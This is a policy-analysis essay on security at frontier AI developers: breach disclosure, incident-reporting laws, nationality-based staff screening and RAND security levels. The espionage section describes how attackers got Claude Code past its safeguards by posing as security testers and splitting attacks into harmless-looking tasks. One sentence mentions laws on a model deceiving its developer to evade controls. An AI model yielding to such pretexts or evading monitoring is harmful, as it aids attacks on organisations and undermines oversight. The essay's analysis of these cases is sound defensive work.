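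Someone may attack a developer's own systems, use its models to attack others, or copy a model through distillation. The developer may be the only one that knows about an attack on its own systems. If spies use its models against other organisations, those organisations need a warning quickly. Copying mainly harms the developer, so the developer has its own reasons to complain.

### The intrusion OpenAI kept to itself

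The hacker who breached OpenAI in 2023 took details about the design of the company's technology from its messaging systems, but did not reach the systems where it builds and keeps its models. Executives told the board about the breach and told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The public found out about 15 months later from the *New York Times*.

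Executives decided not to announce the hack publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government, and the company did not alert the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, as Fortune (2024) reported.

The absence of customer data is a good reason not to warn customers, but it is a poor test of whether a theft matters to national security, because an AI developer's most valuable secrets are about its own methods. OpenAI also judged who the hacker was without asking the agencies that track foreign hackers. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI was wrong, but a report to the FBI would have been a good way to check, because the FBI might have recognised the hacker's servers or techniques from other cases.

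The breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, to write to the board. He argued that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him over an alleged leak and said his security warnings were not the reason.

### The spies who used Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software by itself, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

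The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

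Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, according to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. An organisation attacked on the first day could have waited more than three weeks for a warning. The public report came out on 13 November, about two months after Anthropic detected the campaign.

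Anthropic wrote only that it had notified "relevant authorities" and did not name them, although the targets were in several countries. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) then asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and two US senators, Hassan and Ernst (2025), wrote to the National Cyber Director with questions. Both letters cite Anthropic's public report, which suggests that Congress learned more from the report than from any private notice.

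### What outside analysts doubted

Security researchers usually publish indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers. Other organisations can search their own records for these traces. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published none in November 2025, so organisations it had not contacted could not tell whether the same group had attacked them.

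The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report contained no "actionable intelligence" and that existing defences could already detect the techniques, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could learn which tasks AI had really sped up.

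Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This helped those partners but did little for a small company or a foreign ministry without such an agreement.

Anthropic blames China partly on the basis of evidence it has not released. It has said that the hackers worked from about nine to six, did not work weekends, and paused during a Chinese holiday. Those details would also fit an ordinary Chinese company, or someone imitating one. The overlap with servers and behaviour from earlier Chinese state operations is probably stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not disclose everything.

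Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they might have wanted attention. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, told Congress that the hackers used Claude because American models were the best available.

### What the 2026 threat reports leave out

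Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes technical indicators for several cases, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. The company says that in each case it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but it does not explain how it decides what is appropriate.

One of the cases involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. "Authorities" here could mean agencies in Washington, Kyiv or several other capitals. The difference matters because a targeted organisation, such as a Ukrainian ministry, may need a warning so that it can change its passwords.

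Anthropic was a little more specific about criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. It said it had engaged government authorities, industry partners and victims to deal with the threat. Its account of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations described account bans and extra monitoring, but mentioned no contact with governments beyond the general statement at the start of the report.

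There is also no public count of how often Anthropic goes to the authorities. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It says the company shares technical indicators and findings with government and industry partners "on an ongoing basis", but does not say how many of the 832 accounts Anthropic had passed on.

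Google and OpenAI have also published findings about misuse. Royal Hansen, a Google security executive, told the same House hearing that Google's threat intelligence team had found malware that uses AI models to rewrite itself during an attack. In his opening statement, he called for companies and governments to work together but did not describe how Google notifies an agency about a particular case.

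Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, recorded in mid-2026, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published assessments of copying by distillation on their own platforms. These assessments help outsiders learn what attackers are doing, but they are much less useful for judging whether a government received a warning in time to act on it.

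### Who hears about copying

Developers have been more open about distillation than about attacks on their own systems. Anthropic published its accusations and also wrote to senators about Alibaba, seven weeks after the start of the activity described in the letter.

A developer has good reason to report copying by a competitor, because the complaint makes the competitor look dishonest. Admitting that someone has stolen its research notes, however, makes the developer's own security look weak.

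Anthropic's September account of how it deals with distillation lists account bans, identity checks and technical defences, but does not describe a regular procedure for notifying governments. The company's letter to the senators was a political appeal, and any earlier notice to the FBI would have been separate. Since the June settlement over Fable, Anthropic has also promised to share its misuse reports with the US government before publishing them.

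### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) counts theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so espionage that physically harms no one does not meet that condition.

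Developers must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a frontier model doing certain things, such as carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A developer would therefore not have to report a human spy stealing its model weights under this rule, even though the law counts intangible property and the weights might be worth more than $1 billion.

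The 2025 espionage campaign happened before the law came into force. A similar campaign today would probably not qualify under it, because in the 2025 case people approved the important steps and there was no sign of a billion-dollar loss.

The law covers one kind of incident even if nobody is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls outside a test, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore have to report that its model tried to escape monitoring, but it would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the model if nobody was hurt.

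California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but they do not go automatically to police or intelligence agencies. A developer must tell an appropriate authority, which can be a police force, only when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and it must do so within 24 hours.

The public will learn little from these reports. They are exempt from public records requests, and companies may ask for redactions to protect trade secrets even in the copies legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without naming companies. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report.

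### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to disclose an incident, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can let developers report incidents under federal rules instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

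New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, including some key definitions. If New York now defines an incident as California does, a theft of weights that injures nobody would not count under either law. In that case, New York's shorter deadline would make companies report sooner but would not require them to report more cases of espionage.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their harm to people, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The deadline is two days for serious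 disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. A company that hasn't signed could argue that a theft of model weights is not a serious incident under the act itself, although regulators might answer that the theft seriously harms property. Even for companies that have signed, the criteria for reporting serious incidents are unclear, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*.

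The table applies these rules to espionage that causes no physical harm.

| Event | California | New York, from 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies model weights | No duty to report | Probably none, if its definition follows California's | Report within five days |
| A hacker steals internal messages, as at OpenAI | No duty | Probably none | Depends on whether the breach is "serious" |
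| Someone tries to steal weights and fails | No duty | Probably none | Probably none, unless the attempt itself was a serious breach |
| A state uses a model to spy on others | No duty, unless the losses are enormous and the model acts without real oversight | Probably none | Unclear, depends on the harm |
| A competitor distils a model | No duty | Probably none | Probably none |

Reports under the EU rules go to European regulators, so they would not necessarily reach the FBI or another American agency. These laws could require an American developer to report stolen weights to the EU within five days without requiring it to tell the US government.

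### How developers warn each other

Hackers who lose an account at one company can open another at a competitor, so developers benefit from sharing information. Baker said that each company "can only see what's happening on" its own platform. If OpenAI and Anthropic find that they both received requests from the same server, they may recognise a campaign that each had mistaken for a few odd customers.

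The industry's Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying abilities in their models. Anthropic told Congress that it has threat-sharing agreements with other frontier developers, and that it gave them technical indicators from the 2025 espionage campaign.

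Such sharing can also expose crimes that involve several companies' models. In 2026 Anthropic investigated a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to write messages and other developers' models to suggest replies and create pictures. Anthropic sent the relevant details to those developers, who could then search their own systems for the network's accounts.

The arrangements with US agencies were less settled at the end of 2025. Graham asked Congress for stronger channels, like those used in critical infrastructure sectors. When a congressman asked him what CISA and its parent department could see of AI misuse, he said he was not familiar with the details. He also could not name the office that another member wanted to thank for working with Anthropic. If there was an established channel, it was apparently not well known even among senior staff. Graham runs a research team, so his answers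 don't rule one out.

Anthropic had a formal relationship with CAISI at the Commerce Department, but mainly for testing new models before release. Such tests are a poor substitute for alerting the government when someone is misusing a model.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection from liability when they shared technical information about attacks, but did not require them to share it. At the time of the December 2025 hearing, the law was due to expire in January 2026, and Representative Shri Thanedar called for a ten-year extension.

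Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said on the podcast with Baker that companies and the government also needed a plan for handling reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards. He warned that adversaries might exploit fears about bypasses. After the government cut off access to Fable over one such report, a hostile state could see a false alarm as an easy way to disrupt an American company.

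### Should companies have to report?

Voluntary reporting works best when a company wants people to know. When Graham described the Chinese campaign in his testimony, he also argued for keeping advanced chips from China. The campaign supported a policy that Anthropic already favoured. A company whose weights have been stolen has much less to gain from reporting it, because it could lose customers and face an investigation, so a legal duty to report would matter most in such cases.

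A duty to report would also let one agency see attacks on several companies. It might notice, for example, that the same group had approached an engineer at OpenAI and stolen a password at Google. Without reports from both companies, it might not learn of either incident. Publishing regular totals would also help the public, who otherwise can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing has had no incidents or has kept them quiet.

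The main risk of reporting is that it could expose customers' private conversations. Some of the requests that Chinese developers secretly passed to Claude contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Many of these requests had come through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use. If Anthropic had to hand over the transcripts as evidence of copying, it would give an agency the private data of people who had never chosen to use Claude.

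Innocent customers could also end up in the reports. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a model should flag requests to find weaknesses in a computer system. Both hackers and the people who fix those weaknesses make such requests. If a developer had to report every one, agencies would receive many reports about ordinary security work. A penalty for late reports might make this worse, because companies would report doubtful cases to protect themselves.

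Close ties to one government are a problem for companies with customers around the world. OpenAI and Anthropic already hire from American intelligence agencies. A broad duty to report to the US government would give foreign customers another reason to worry about who reads their conversations. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies partly because China can force them to share data with its intelligence services. A bank in Frankfurt could apply the same reasoning to Anthropic if American law required it to report customers' suspicious requests.

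Foreign governments might also object because a report on an attack against a European ministry could reveal how to break into it. An American agency that also spies abroad might be tempted to use the weakness before warning anyone.

A duty to report only attacks on the developer itself would avoid many of these problems. A report about stolen weights or research files would mostly contain server addresses, times and file names, with few customer conversations. The duty could have covered the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, in which no weights were taken, if it also applied to research secrets. When spies use a model against others, it would be more useful to require the developer to warn the victims quickly, wherever they are, and let them decide which government to call.

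## Can staff be screened by nationality, and does screening work?

A US developer can check its employees' backgrounds and monitor how they use its systems, but it generally can't reject an applicant for being Chinese. Screening by nationality is also a poor way to find spies, because nearly everyone it flags is innocent and it misses spies who come from other countries or hold American passports. Some senators and technology investors still want developers to scrutinize their foreign staff more closely.

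### What employment law allows

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by national origin, meaning the country a person or their ancestors come from. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. This protection covers citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas.

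A developer may refuse to sponsor any work visas. But if it sponsored Indian engineers and turned away Chinese ones, it would risk a claim under Title VII. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that Title VII doesn't prohibit discrimination by citizenship itself, but that a citizenship rule is illegal if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin.

A developer may still limit a job to citizens, or to "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and protected refugees), if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Classified work is the main example, because security clearances generally go only to citizens. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic can therefore keep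 non-citizens off classified projects, but the clearance doesn't justify excluding them from its other work.

The deemed-export rule restricts what some foreign employees may see, but it doesn't regulate hiring. The table shows how the rules apply to a job that no law or contract reserves for US persons.

| Applicant | Can the developer refuse to hire them over citizenship? | Might it need a licence to show them controlled technology? |
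|---|---|---|
| US citizen born in China | No | No |
| Chinese citizen with permanent residence | Usually not | No |
| Iranian citizen with asylum | No | No |
| Chinese citizen who needs a work visa | Only under a policy that doesn't single out Chinese applicants | Yes |
| Canadian citizen born in China who needs a work visa | Only under a policy that doesn't single out people of Chinese origin | Rarely, because BIS goes by the most recent citizenship |

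If an employee needs a licence, the developer can apply for one and keep her away from the controlled technology in the meantime. The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos likewise cut off access for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sen. Schiff's office (2026) noted, but did not require Anthropic to dismiss them.

### The General Motors settlement

In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 civil penalty to settle a Justice Department case over its export compliance checks. The company had required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport for these checks before they could start work. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so the company did not need to know their nationality. It had also combined the checks with the separate process for confirming that a new employee may work in the United States.

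The department advised employers to keep the two processes separate. A developer can ask every new employee whether they are a US person, and ask about other citizenships only if the answer is no.

Honda Aircraft made the simpler mistake of limiting jobs to citizens and permanent residents because it misread the export rules, and it paid a $44,626 penalty in 2019. Neither penalty is large for a company the size of OpenAI, but a rejected applicant can also bring a claim.

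Enforcement also depends on who runs the Justice Department. In 2023 the department sued SpaceX, which had cited export rules as a reason not to hire refugees and people granted asylum. It dropped the case in 2025, after the administration changed, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

### The senators' letters

On 29 April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the letter, published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them can access model weights. *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (Axios, 2026) described the letter as a sign that lawmakers were worrying about insiders as well as hackers.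 The senators wanted answers by late May, but none of the companies appears to have published its reply.

The senators asked which roles, if any, are so sensitive that Chinese nationals may not hold them. A company that named such a role might be admitting to illegal discrimination, unless a law or contract required the restriction.

The senators cite an April 2025 report that says China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that people with family or money in China are especially vulnerable to pressure. In Boing Boing's *FBI to Silicon Valley firms* (2021), an FBI agent gave the example of Chinese agents threatening to deny dialysis to an employee's mother in China.

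This is a serious reason to worry about coercion, but it doesn't justify using Chinese citizenship to measure the risk. An American citizen with a mother in Shanghai is open to the same threat, while a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California may not be. The letter's main example, the jury's verdict against former Google engineer Linwei Ding, has also become weaker since April, because a judge overturned his espionage convictions in August.

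### Calls to hire Americans

The arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI in October 2026 revived the argument over foreign staff. Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued for focusing on US citizens. The law reserves many jobs at a weapons maker for US persons, but an AI developer that hired only citizens for ordinary research would probably break the law.

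In March the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, also told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the Pentagon's dispute with the company. But by August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had found that the government relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, a lack of "trust" that it linked to the company's public criticism. In September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk because it accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a risk, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

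The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had stepped up screening of new and existing staff, according to the Israeli news site CTech. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to offer "willing" companies partnerships that include help with vetting staff, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. This help could be useful because an agency may know that an applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer, which an ordinary background check would not reveal.

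### How many spies are there?

Nobody has published a reliable count of spies at frontier AI companies. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported in October 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90% sure that Chinese spies were working at OpenAI and Anthropic. His former job makes his opinion worth considering, but no public evidence supports the 90% figure, and no court has found that an insider at either company worked for China.

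Someone could also agree with Coxon's estimate and still think that more than 99.9% of the staff were loyal. If the two companies employ 10,000 people between them, and each employee independently has a 1 in 4,300 chance of being a Chinese spy, the chance of at least one spy is about 90%, but the expected number is only between two and three.

Other figures suggest that foreign states are trying hard to get sensitive information, but they don't measure how many employees have agreed to help. The Pentagon's security agency counted roughly 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get such information from defence contractors and universities in fiscal 2025, up from more than 2,700 the year before, according to IANS. Total reports of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, in which a spy feigns romantic interest,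 had nearly doubled in a year.

The think tank ITIF (2025) calls insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage. Its paper *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* cites a 2019 *New York Times* report that 600 people recruited through China's Thousand Talents Program worked for US companies. The program paid scientists to bring their research to China, so membership is a good reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but it doesn't prove theft. The figure of 600 covers all industries, not just AI.

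ITIF gives two examples of recruits who stole secrets, Xiaoqing Zheng at General Electric and Xiaorong You at Coca-Cola. Both were US citizens, so a rule against employing Chinese nationals would not have applied to them.

### What developers could lose

American AI companies depend heavily on people from abroad. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's 300 top AI researchers were American. She called foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it wants to hire these people, but other evidence also supports the claim that US companies rely on them. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China and 37% in the United States.

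When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, it named 11 new researchers. All were immigrants, and seven came from China, according to the *New York Times*. A rule that kept Chinese-born staff away from the lab's most sensitive work would have excluded most of that group.

Some researchers may leave even if nobody restricts their work. Yao Shunyu, a physicist from China, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. He attributed about 40% of his decision to his objection to Anthropic's statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation". The US kept his skills because he moved to another American company. His is the best-known resignation of this kind, but one case isn't enough to tell how common such objections are.

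After the October arrest, OpenAI employees discussed whether the administration would press the company to stop hiring foreigners. The arrested engineer was a permanent resident who had lived in the country for more than a decade, according to *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Foreign colleagues with similar backgrounds could reasonably worry that their employer would now treat them as suspects.

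### The China Initiative

The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to stop Chinese economic espionage, but in many cases it accused academics of hiding Chinese funding or jobs. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then.

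That conviction rate makes the initiative look worse than it was, because some defendants were abroad and other cases were still open. But prosecutors dropped or lost several cases against professors who had done nothing criminal. When the department ended the initiative, it said it had found no evidence of prejudiced decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful impression of bias.

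Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the initiative's last months and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving doesn't mean someone will leave. Still, a researcher who goes back to China legally takes her knowledge with her, and the US can't prevent that by guarding files.

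### The accused who were not Chinese

Focusing on Chinese staff would also draw attention away from other governments. The OpenAI defendant is Saudi, and WVTF's *DOJ Charges 2 Former Twitter Employees With Spying For Saudi Arabia* (2019) describes an earlier Silicon Valley case involving Saudi Arabia. In November 2026 the FBI arrested a Russian accused of stalking employees of an American technology company for his government (Ruffino, *Alleged Russian agent arrested for spying on Silicon Valley tech firm*, 2026). Staff screening would not have found him because he didn't work there.

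### Why most people a check flags are innocent

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when spies are rare. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are spies, and uses a check that catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. On average, it would flag four spies and about 100 innocent people.

| | Spies | Innocent staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | About 100 | About 104 |
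| Not flagged | 1 | About 4,895 | About 4,896 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

Of the 104 people the screening flags, 100 (about 96%) are innocent. If there were only one spy, more than 99% of those flagged would be innocent.

Real checks may do worse. In 2003 the US National Research Council worked through a similar example for lie detectors. In a group of 10,000 employees with 10 spies, a test that caught eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. Most private employers are not allowed to use lie detectors on their staff.

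Screening by nationality does much worse than the check in the table. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 staff are Chinese citizens and four of the five spies are among them, an assumption that favours nationality screening. Flagging all 500 finds the same four spies but puts 496 innocent people under suspicion. At 20 hours per investigation, that creates about five years' work for one investigator, compared with about one year for the check in the table.

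### What to do with a flag

A developer that dismissed everyone the first check flagged would lose about 25 innocent employees for each spy. It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to look at evidence about what the person has done, such as unusual downloads or an undisclosed second job. If a second check had the same error rates and worked independently of the first, it would leave about three spies and two innocent people flagged. The two checks must use different evidence, though. If both flag people for frequent calls to China, the second will mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

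The developer can also concentrate its checks on the jobs that matter most. Suppose 200 people can get to the model weights and two of them are spies. The original check would wrongly flag only about four people, so the developer could investigate each case properly. Checking only these jobs is also easier to defend legally, as long as everyone in them goes through the same check, regardless of nationality. But it does little to protect research secrets, which far more people know.

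Screening will miss some spies, so the developer also needs controls that work without identifying them. Requiring two people to approve access to the weights applies to all five spies in the example, including the one the check missed. It also covers an employee who was loyal when she joined but came under pressure later, which a check at hiring can't predict.

Employees under pressure may be the best source of warnings, because they know about a threat before any monitoring system could detect it. The engineer whose mother needs dialysis is more likely to tell her employer if the company has promised to help staff who report threats, and less likely if she thinks it already suspects her because she is Chinese.

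## How secure are the companies by outside standards, and who checks?

Outside estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3 on RAND's scale, or slightly below. That is enough to stop most criminals but not a leading intelligence service, and Anthropic's statements about its own limits are consistent with this. Readers can't easily check these estimates. Outside assessors now work inside both companies, but it is unclear whether they assess protection against theft.

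### What SL3 and SL4 ask for

The table gives some of the measures RAND lists for SL3, the first of its security levels meant to stop insiders, and SL4, the first meant to stop state intelligence services.

| Area | SL3 | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Insider-threat programme, a way to report risks, warnings that the company monitors access to weights | Advanced insider-threat programme, occasional integrity tests, vetting of investors |
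| Using the weights | Only through software that makes copying hard, with approval from more than one person | Specialised hardware for every outside connection |
| Storing the weights | A few central places, on devices used for nothing else | Isolated storage, with output limits built into hardware |
| Buildings | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices | More guards, no personal devices near the weights |
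| Detection | Automated alerts, manual review, decoys that attract intruders | Logs that hardware protects from tampering |
| Testing | An elite outside team that sees the code and also tries insider attacks | Repeated attempts to steal the weights, by people who have dealt with intelligence agencies |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four |

The SL3 measures against insiders mostly limit what employees can do with the access they need for their jobs. For example, a researcher can run an experiment on the model, but the software she uses has no command for copying the weights.

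RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recruited by a spy in a given year, the chance of at least one being recruited that year would be about 3% with 30 people and about 63% with 1,000. RAND pointed out that more restrictive software makes this choice easier, because staff can then work with the model without being able to copy it.

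Independent layers matter because any single defence can fail. If each layer stops nine attacks in ten, two layers let through 1 in 100 and four let through 1 in 10,000. These figures hold only if the layers fail independently. An administrator who can switch off both the alerts and the copying limits can get past two layers at once.

At SL4, RAND advises against relying on ordinary software at critical points, because a state service may know of flaws that nobody else has found. A hacker who takes over a server can switch off an egress limit set in its software, but not one built into separate hardware. Many of the experts also recommended confidential computing, in which a chip protects the weights even while the model is running, so that someone who controls the server can't simply read them. RAND judged in mid-2024 that this technology was not yet ready for large-scale use.

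SL4 requires that the security team be able to refuse compromises that other managers want, and that the company put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A recruiter has complained that security teams at AI companies have no veto, which suggests that some companies are far from meeting this standard. OpenAI and Anthropic have made more progress on staff experience, since both have hired people from American intelligence agencies.

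### What outsiders have concluded

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the paper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3, well below what they needed against China.

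Faisal says Rosen studied both companies' security practices, but does not explain what she examined or which SL3 measures she found missing. Her background makes her judgement worth taking seriously, but readers cannot check it. Reuters could not independently verify the *Financial Times* report.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt a precise grade, because the company may have secret security measures. But an outsider doesn't need to see everything to conclude that a company falls short of a level, since one serious gap is enough.

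Anthropic has described such a gap itself. SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, but Anthropic does not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", such as employees who can get access to the weights. This supports Rosen's verdict on Anthropic. The verdict on OpenAI depends more on what Rosen and the two unnamed people say.

Anthropic added this exclusion to its safety policy in May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its stricter security standard. Critics concluded the company changed the standard because it could not meet the old one. The timing supports this view, although Anthropic may only have been spelling out a limit it had always assumed.

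In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also treated state attackers who combine several unknown software flaws as "out of scope". It said no frontier developer, itself included, met the bar for stopping such attackers and sophisticated insiders. The claim about its competitors is less reliable than the admission about itself, because Anthropic can't inspect their systems and looks better if everyone has the same problem.

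Other estimates are similar. In *Security*, a talk at an event run by the research group FAR.AI, Thiergart said that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4. The blog post *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. The sources may have relied on much of the same public information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate inspections of the companies would be.

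The consulting firm Gladstone AI reached a harsher verdict in April 2025, after what War on the Rocks (2025) called "extraordinary inside access". It found that an attacker could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000, and that Chinese-made parts could give China a way in. That access makes its findings more valuable than guesses from public documents. But the $20,000 attack would be sabotage rather than theft, and the report came out before OpenAI and Anthropic expanded their security teams in 2026.

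The estimates on RAND's scale cover only model weights. The companies may be weaker at protecting their research methods, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes of attack.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI promise

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they plan to add when a model has them. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the framework recommends level 2 for models that cross its thresholds for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and level 4 for models that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had put level 2 in place.

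Level 2 does not cover insiders. Under this plan, Google DeepMind could have a model that gives serious help with biological weapons without all of RAND's protections against a disloyal employee. The threshold for level 4 is also high. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* quotes it as AI that "can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline" at a competitive cost. A spy who stole a model just short of that threshold would get something nearly as useful. Google DeepMind has since updated the framework, so its recommendations may have changed.

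OpenAI uses its own thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In 2025 it said it had sufficiently reduced the risks from its "High" models, but did not say which kinds of attacker it could stop. Google DeepMind's promise is easier to check because an outsider can compare its defences with RAND's list, while OpenAI's wording leaves more to the company's judgement.

Anthropic promised more than either in an earlier version of its policy, which included a future standard meant to stop states from stealing weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* called this little better than "trust us" because Anthropic had not explained how it would meet the standard. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

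### What each kind of checker can see

| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Potentially everything | Problems the company hasn't found, while readers miss whatever it leaves out |
| Scoring of public documents | What the company has written | Secret measures, and published ones that staff ignore |
| SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate | Records and controls within an agreed scope | Systems outside the scope, and attackers the auditor didn't consider |
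| Penetration test or bug hunt | The ways in that the testers find | Other ways in, including any the rules put off limits |
| Assessors inside the company | Internal documents, staff and models | Anything outside their agreed subject |

A company knows its own defences best but has the most reason to overstate them, so its admissions of weakness are more credible than its assurances that it is secure. The subjects a company chooses to emphasise also matter. Anthropic devoted the main part of its February 2026 risk report to sabotage by AI models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and described the security of its model weights in an appendix.

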